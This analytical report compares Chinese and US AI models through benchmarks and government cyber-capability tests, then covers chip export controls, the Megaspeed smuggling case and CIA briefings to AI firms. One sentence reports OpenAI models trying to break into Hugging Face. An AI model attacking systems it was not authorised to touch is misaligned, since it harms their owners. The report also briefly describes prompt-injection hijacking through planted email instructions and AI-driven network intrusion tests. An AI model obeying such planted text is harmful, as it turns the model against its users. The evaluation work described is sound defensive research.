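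Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. But Moonshot acknowledged in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index, also ranked K3 third, behind those two. K3 came first on a web page design leaderboard run by the evaluator Arena.

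### Weeks or months

The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." The article relied mainly on Arena's rankings and K3's price, which was 40% below Opus 4.8's. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as writing that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

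Others still put China months behind. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3* estimated the gap at three to five months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months and probably six (thezvi, *On Kimi K3*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that K3 had narrowed the gap but was brittle in a way that suggested Moonshot had tuned it to the tests. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but Mowshowitz does not, and he also expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on tests.

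Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 matched American models released 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier, by scaling01's calculation. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which accounts for each test's difficulty, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Programming and agent tasks (those in which a model carries out a series of actions) made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 was good at both. Of Moonshot's own 35 tests, 24 covered vision or agent work and none covered hacking. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

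These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3, not how long China will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch's index and estimated that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. This estimate is longer than the other figures because American scores were rising faster. It is also much less certain and covers only general ability. In hacking, Zhipu's model roughly matched Mythos Preview after five months.

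### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It assumes that each model has one level of ability, θ, and each task one level of difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI has a computer find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4. For two models facing the same task,

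ratio of their odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

CAISI used this method in April 2026 on the larger version of DeepSeek's V4. These are some of the scores NIST published, in per cent except for the last row.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
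| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| **Ability in points** | **1,260** | **999** | **800** |

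GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460 ÷ 400)). If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time. The percentages in the table look closer than this because each test mixes tasks that nearly every model solves with tasks that hardly any model solves.

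CAISI estimates the lag by plotting the best American models by release date, fitting a straight line through their scores, and finding when that line reached V4's score. V4 scored 800 points, level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the lag is about eight months.

V4's score has a statistical error of only 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in roughly eight months, or about 57 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points changes the lag by about two weeks.

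### The objection to private tests

The choice of tests can change the measured lag by months. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. V4 also beat Opus 4.6 on four of the last six tests in CAISI's table, but the eight-month figure depends heavily on the first three, where V4 did much worse.

Outsiders can't fully check those three results. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of the government, made the abstract puzzles and shares them with only a few testers. The hacking puzzles are public, but CAISI ran V4 on only some of them and estimated its results on the rest. Critics can reasonably object that a government office with an interest in the answer is asking people to trust tests they can't see. Small choices in test setup also affect scores. When CAISI tested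 GLM-5.2, a later model from Zhipu, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt the developer had supplied.

There are still good reasons to use private tests. A developer can't train on tasks it has never seen, by accident or on purpose. The public mathematics tests have also become too easy to separate the leading models, since all three in the table score above 90% on every one. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. The private results are probably the better guide to the gap, but "about eight months" is much less precise than the 28-point error suggests.

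The figure also went out of date quickly. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarised CAISI's finding as a widening gap. But in July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Zhipu model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which is a lag of six months.

### How well K3 could hack

A week after K3's release, British and American government testers jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests. In ExploitBench, a model gets a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The test has 41 flaws and gives partial credit for progress towards taking control. The other test was the 32-step simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the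 first model to take over. Every model had ten attempts.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3's score of zero on arbitrary code execution is the most reassuring number in the table, because an attacker who can run any code on a target controls it. K3 took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best American models. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The average American scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* and the joint study.

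K3 did far worse here than on Moonshot's own tests, where it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of those 35 tests. Opus 4.8 had scored 38% on ExploitBench in CAISI's study of GLM-5.2 earlier in July. That score is only roughly comparable with K3's, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that study and 24% in the joint one.

The samples were small. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, and zero in 41 is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. The testers could run only a selection of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models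 than the testers did.

The British institute had already made a separate estimate, which did not include K3. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It tested models on simulated networks and on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task. The institute thought it had slightly underrated the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. It also warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made.

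The table collects these estimates and shows how far the lag of a single model can vary.

| Model | Measured on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | tests DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | simulated network (UK AISI) | more than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | tests in five fields (NIST) | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 4 |
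| GLM-5.2 | general ability (CAISI) | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated network (UK AISI) | just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 |

Chinese models generally look closest to US models on short, public tests and furthest behind on long or private ones. An attack on a company or a research project is more like the long tests than the short ones.

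### From October to December

Moonshot announced an improved version, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, up from K3's 44, and ranked fourth in the world (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). On CyberGym, a test of software-security work, it scored 95%, up from K3's 58%. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The high score and the limit could both be real if the model refuses harmful requests, but Moonshot published the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), and people who have a model's weights can often train such refusals away. K3.1 Pro remained weak at scientific computing, scoring 38% on one test in Moonshot's own comparison, while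 GPT-6 Astra scored 68%.

In the same month, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. By late November, Ahmed was warning of a lag of up to nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). On 8 December, no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The best, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2, whereas in January the best Chinese model had been only 4 points behind (Huxiu, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？*, 2026).

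Part of that change came from a new version of the Artificial Analysis index, which gave 60% of the weight to private questions and 55% to complex agent tasks. K3.1 Pro's 55 points in October would have easily beaten MiniMax-M4, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. But American models also improved. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese one by 1.

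The measured lag also rises and falls with the timing of releases. As Mowshowitz points out, China seems to fall a day further behind each day it releases nothing, then to catch up all at once. The lag was at a low point in this cycle in July and probably at a high point in early December. A fair comparison would use the same point in each cycle, or a trend over many releases.

### Distillation and the Fable allegation

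In the original form of distillation, a small model learns from the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, not these probabilities, so an outside developer trains its own model to imitate the text. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, writes that developers send a target model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries, which lets them skip much of an expensive training process. American companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling those models.

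Distillation can cost very little. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each. At $20 per million tokens, roughly what Anthropic charged for Opus 5.5's output, the 5 billion tokens would cost $100,000. Those tokens equal about 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, so distillation can't replace the main stage of training. It is most useful at the end, after the model has acquired broad knowledge, for training it to reason and carry out tasks.

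Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. The United States restricts exports of the GB300, but Chinese companies could rent such chips abroad before its November rule on remote access, so Moonshot's access to them, even if confirmed, would not prove smuggling.

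The public evidence of distillation is mostly indirect. McGuire notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude, which is consistent with distillation but could also result from training on the many Claude conversations on the internet. The Decoder cites K3's weak hacking ability as further evidence. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would provide few examples of advanced hacking, and a model trained on them might match Claude at programming while remaining weak at hacking.

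Several observers doubted that distillation explained much of this. A security researcher whom thezvi quotes could not see how a model could lose hacking ability without getting worse at programming, because the skills overlap so much. Another suspected that open-weight models reasoned less well. Zhipu's September model and K3.1 Pro also weaken the argument from hacking, because both were much better at security work than K3 even though Anthropic's blocks should have limited them too.

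The dates weaken the claim about Fable in particular. Anthropic released Fable 5 37 days before K3, and the US export order kept it offline for about 18 of those days, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of normal access. K3's main training data reportedly ended in early 2026, so Fable's outputs could have improved the last stage of training but not the base model. Moonshot might have used older Claude models for longer, as Anthropic has alleged. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed but was "nothing close to the whole story", which seems about right. Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation helped.

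### Should the US ban Chinese open-weight models?

People soon used K3 to argue for policies they already wanted. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called the release "concerning" and used it to argue against regulating American AI, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that the administration also made new threats against Chinese companies. Some people pushed for restrictions on Chinese models inside the United States.

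One argument for a ban is that cheap Chinese models take customers from American companies, which expect customers' fees to pay for their data centres (Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*). This argument weakened between July and December. By December, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index at an average of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. If American models stay cheaper for the same quality, customers will switch to them without a ban. Axios pointed out that restrictions at home would do nothing to keep foreign customers.

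Security is a better reason, at least for government offices and companies that run power grids or hospitals. A model might contain hidden flaws, or an attacker might hijack it by planting instructions in an email that it reads. But the risk varies from model to model. CAISI found that publicly known hijacking attacks never worked against GLM-5.2. The model also resisted new attacks better than other open-weight models, though less well than American closed ones. Requiring every model to pass such tests would address this danger more directly than banning models by nationality.

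A ban would mainly affect American businesses, since criminals and foreign spies could keep using their own copies. K3 is too large for ordinary computers. Even at 4 bits per weight, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Most American users therefore reach it through hosting companies, which the government could order to stop offering it.

A ban would also deprive defenders of a tool. In July, when OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a site that distributes open-weight models, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to help fight off the attack. UK AISI uses open-weight models in some of its own safety research and lists other benefits, including privacy and low cost. Published weights can't be withdrawn, which is a serious problem, but an American ban would not solve it because Moonshot publishes its models in China.

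The narrower options, security tests for sensitive uses and disclosure of what customers are relying on, therefore look more sensible. Moonshot did not submit K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review before release, and the government has little direct power to make it do so. It could instead require American hosting companies to wait until a model has passed government tests before offering it.

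### Does the lag matter at all?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has argued that the absolute capability of Chinese models matters more than their lag. A model that can help an attacker shut down a hospital is dangerous whether or not America has a better one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* similarly argued that V4 could reshape geopolitics without leading on performance.

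K3's results on the simulated network support CNAS. The best American models were six or seven times as likely to succeed, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46. If an attempt with K3 costs about $50, 22 attempts cost about $1,100. K3 may therefore be good enough for a criminal choosing among many poorly defended companies, even though Mythos is better. Repetition works less well against an alert defender, who might notice the early failures.

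The lag matters more to defenders because it gives them time for repairs like those of Project Glasswing. A seven-month lag gives them seven months to find flaws, write patches and persuade customers to install them. If the lag were only a few weeks, many customers would still be unprotected when a similar open-weight model appeared. The danger at any time depends on what defenders have already fixed as well as what attackers can do, so absolute capability alone can't measure it.

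War between two well-equipped states depends even more on relative strength. If both sides use AI to jam radars, find submarines and plan strikes, an improvement on one side can cancel out an improvement on the other. If both countries doubled their pace, the lag would fall from eight months to four, but the gap in ability would stay the same. Attackers everywhere, however, would get each new level of hacking skill four months after it first appeared in the US, instead of eight.

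## Megaspeed and the closing of the overseas route to chips

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. In 2024 and 2025 it recorded about $13.3 billion in deals for Nvidia systems that require an American licence to be sent to China. On 8 December 2026 US prosecutors alleged that a Chinese businessman had shipped servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The case is the best public test of whether the United States can enforce its chip controls abroad, and the rest of the argument for the controls depends on that enforcement.

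### Smuggling, buying abroad and renting

**Smuggling** means taking restricted chips into China without a licence, which has been illegal since the first controls. Until the October 2023 revision, Chinese companies could legally **buy the chips through foreign subsidiaries**.

Renting chips remained legal until November 2026. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek rented A100s to get around the early controls, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance".

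These routes can be hard to tell apart. A Chinese company can set up a firm in Singapore, transfer the shares to somebody else and rent the firm's chips. This used to be legal if the new owner was genuine, but if the owner was a front, the firm needed a licence for every restricted chip it bought.

No reliable total exists for any of the routes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. BIS did not say how much rented computing power was at issue when it announced its November rule, as EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The table converts the few available figures into rough chip counts. It assumes that the servers in the criminal case cost $50,000 per chip, including the rest of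 the server, and that a rack of 72 GB300s, one of Nvidia's best chips, costs $4 million.

| Figure | Route | Chips | Combined TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS's central estimate for 2024 | smuggling | 140,000 | 2.2 billion, if all were H100s |
| $2.5 billion of servers in the criminal case | alleged smuggling | about 50,000 | 0.8 billion (H100s) to 1.8 billion (B200s) |
| $804 million order in Megaspeed's records | purchase abroad | about 14,500 | 0.9 billion |
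| Huawei's planned output of 950PRs in 2026, for comparison | made in China | 750,000 | 6 billion |

The figures may overlap, so they can't be added up. Still, if they are roughly right, the overseas routes have given China a meaningful amount of compute. The $804 million order alone would buy about seven times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and each would be much faster.

### From new owner to "no sell" list

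McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, uses New York Times reporting to trace Megaspeed's early history. Three weeks after the October 2023 revision, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, transferred Megaspeed to a newly incorporated Singapore firm. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and had never run a data centre. It ended the year with $33 million in total assets.

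Alibaba then became Megaspeed's anchor customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

Internal records reviewed by Reuters show $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, deposits, loans and related transactions, though this total may count some hardware more than once. Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, made agreements for Blackwell-based systems and for computing capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The unit's deposits totaled $3.6 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026). That is more than 100 times Megaspeed's assets at the end of 2023.

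The combination of a new owner, no experience and a Chinese anchor customer, just after a rule had made Singaporean ownership valuable, should have prompted questions. Large deposits are not evidence of a crime, since some American cloud companies also grew quickly by borrowing against contracts with a few big customers.

The US government investigated, but slowly. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. But Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies. One possible source is Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which is on the Entity List. According to McGuire, American companies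 can sell Aivres AI chips without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

### What prosecutors have charged

Prosecutors have charged three people but not Megaspeed. Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, allegedly conspired with Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, one of its former sales managers. The three allegedly aimed to divert more than $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

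The alleged method matters for policy because it defeated physical inspections. The group showed inspectors dummy copies after the real servers had gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his companies to hide orders placed for Megaspeed and its customers, some of which had ties to the Chinese military.

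Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Shao and Chang are fugitives. A fourth man, a former Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty in October. Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025.

Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Alice Huang, barred her from returning and are still investigating, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026). American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The New York Times also reported that Alibaba, for which Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips, had co-founded a laboratory with military ties. Alibaba called the claims "groundless", according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026).

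The guilty plea is evidence that a smuggling scheme existed, but Megaspeed's part in it remains an allegation. Nobody has shown publicly that Megaspeed was legally a Chinese company or that the PLA used chips it bought. If it was a genuine Singaporean company, much of what it did for Alibaba may have been lawful renting.

### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Nvidia's chief executive testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China illegally. He also said he had not known that Megaspeed was diverting any, and that he could not be held responsible for where Nvidia's customers resold its products. The Straits Times reports that he told Congress he had seen no evidence of such diversion. Prosecutors announced their charges five days later.

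Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and Huang gave no number. McGuire considers this the most important unanswered question. It is also unclear which data centres received the chips and whether Nvidia ignored warning signs. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and it has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations.

McGuire, who favours strict controls, sees "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and considers it risky to leave enforcement to private companies. That risk exists even if Nvidia broke no law. A chipmaker usually knows more about its customers than BIS does, but it loses a sale whenever its checks find a problem.

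### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted renting remote access to advanced chips in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. According to a BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

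A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows the centre will supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million per data centre (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that already has the chips also needs a licence to start renting them to such customers. Operators that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

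Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Buyers whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The government can add countries to the list, and it threatens to penalize countries that tolerate evasion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also tightened its presumption that advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips, which it set out in January 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. A chip designer could help overcome the presumption by becoming "authorised", partly by applying for government approval. From April 2026, that status lapsed 180 days after the application, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The November rule gives designers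 in countries that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Singapore, fewer ways to overcome the presumption. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips from TSMC through a Singaporean front.

Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s. With that many chips, DeepSeek could have repeated V3's training in about five months and V4's in about 15, so the limit still permits serious work but probably rules out a competitive frontier model. Chinese companies could also rent just under the limit from each of many data centres, which would work well for serving users but would be awkward for a single training run, because its chips must constantly exchange results.

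McGuire says the rule prohibits China from renting large quantities of chips, but under its text BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products for users. The same chips can train a language model, and an outsider may struggle to tell which use they are being put to. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that in earlier rules the United States repeatedly underestimated China's ability to work around technical thresholds, and this exemption looks like an obvious way around the new rule.

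The rule would probably have stopped Megaspeed from growing as it did. Its suppliers would have needed licences for Singapore, and renting large amounts of compute to Alibaba would also have required one. Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand would have raised the same licensing questions. But the rule does not stop Chinese affiliates from buying chips inside the United States. A group of senators asked Commerce to deal with such affiliates four days before the rule came out, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes.

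Renting from data centres inside the United States is another gap, since the rule applies only when chips move abroad or change use there. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would close part of this gap (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*; Institute for Security and Technology).

Before the rule, some people saw renting as the safer way to let Chinese companies use American chips, because the owner could cut them off. Cutting off a customer stops future work, but the customer can keep any finished model it has already downloaded. A 10-gigabit connection could transfer a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 20 minutes.

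### Three bills in the defence bill

Congress is close to writing parts of the policy into law. On 9 December The Business Times reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The three bills have got further than the GAIN AI Act did a year earlier.

The **AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The administration already refuses such sales, so little would change immediately, but the president could not trade Blackwell chips for rare earths or anything else during that time. The ban would not cover the H200.

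According to McGuire, the **MATCH Act** would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the silicon to print finer lines. These are the best chipmaking lithography machines China can still buy. SMIC would keep the machines it already has, so the ban would limit its growth more than its current output.

The **Chip Security Act** is aimed at smuggling. As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in 2025, it would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and sellers to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. One method is for a trusted computer to send a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

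distance ≤ 100 km × reply time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A dummy server couldn't answer at all, so this check might have caught the alleged Super Micro scheme, in which dummy servers were said to have fooled inspectors. The check would not reveal who was renting the chip, and a slow reply could just mean a bad connection.

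### Do location checks create a security risk?

Nvidia argued in 2025 that building tracking or remote shutdown into chips would give hackers a new target and make customers distrust American products. Chinese regulators cited American proposals to track chips when they summoned the company over the H20 that summer. A foreign government or bank has reason to worry, because a location check might reveal where sensitive work takes place, and a badly designed one could let an attacker in.

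The objection applies much more strongly to a remote off switch than to a timed reply, which needs no access to the customer's data. In December 2025 Nvidia itself was developing optional software that could verify a chip's location, which suggests a safe version is possible. But an optional check is of little use against a buyer who wants to hide where the chips are. Smugglers might also keep chips offline or extract the secret keys. Even so, if a batch of chips stopped responding soon after delivery, BIS could investigate those first.

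### The cost to allies and American firms

The five-country rule treats local companies worse than American ones. An American cloud company can put restricted chips in Malaysia without a licence if the seller reports the sale, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS can justify this by the difficulty of checking foreign owners, and the Megaspeed case supports that argument. But governments in the region may also see the rule as a trade advantage for American firms. On 20 November, President Trump said the US would not let data centres go to other countries because China would take them all, which added to the uncertainty about US policy. EconoTimes reports that he gave no details and had not briefed his officials.

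American companies lose business too. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that restrictions on remote access would probably limit AI innovation in the United States. A report carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that foreign makers of chipmaking tools had used unilateral American controls to win Chinese customers, and it recommended persuading allies to adopt the controls too. The MATCH Act would close part of the gap between American and allied controls by restricting the Dutch company ASML as well. Because this would come at ASML's expense, the Dutch government would be less likely to cooperate on the next control if it had not agreed to this one.

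China could also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that the remote-access rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, Tao reports. Its 2025 rare-earth controls showed that it can do more than protest. The best argument for accepting that risk is that the rule withholds something China would find hard to replace. Even in the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", pointing to the cost of large training clusters.

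### Can BIS enforce all this?

BIS is a small office with worldwide responsibilities. In 2025 CNAS noted that BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. The government replies that it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under Trump and raised penalties across export-control cases eighteenfold. Even a high-priority investigation can take a long time. In the Megaspeed case, nearly 18 months passed between the inspection in Singapore and the December charges. Commerce paused its own inquiry during that time at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

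High prices make the job harder. If s is the share of shipments that officials seize, P the price in China and c the cost of buying and moving a server, smuggling makes money on average when

(1 − s) × P > c

In October, a Blackwell server sold for about $2.8 million in China. If smugglers can buy and move each server for $500,000, a figure chosen for illustration, they still make a profit when officials seize four out of five. Prison is a better deterrent than seizure, but only for people American or allied police can reach. Tighter controls also raise the Chinese price, and closing the rental route will send some customers to smugglers.

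Smugglers can't easily replace large-scale renting, though. Nvidia's newest systems come as liquid-cooled racks that weigh over a tonne, and thousands of them need a data centre, a great deal of electricity and regular repairs. Hiding a few hundred chips for a weapons laboratory is much easier than hiding 50,000 for a frontier model. The November rule is therefore more likely to slow companies like Alibaba than to keep the PLA from getting the chips it needs for narrow military projects.

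Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, either. By the formula used for DeepSeek, if methods improve fourfold a year, each doubling of a Chinese developer's compute lets it reach a given level of capability six months sooner. Closing both routes would therefore add about half a year to the American lead if smuggling and renting had doubled the developer's compute, but less than a month if they had added only a tenth. Nobody outside the companies can tell which estimate is closer without knowing the number of chips, which senators asked Huang to provide.

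## How US intelligence watches Chinese AI

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving top-secret intelligence and analysis to leading American AI companies. One current and two former officials told the newspaper that the aim was to help the companies stay ahead of China. One of the former officials said the agency had created a new unit for the work. Stan writes that the briefings cover both China's progress and the American technologies that Chinese spies are trying to get.

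Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, but the Post could not confirm which of them take part or how detailed the briefings are. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies declined or did not respond, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026).

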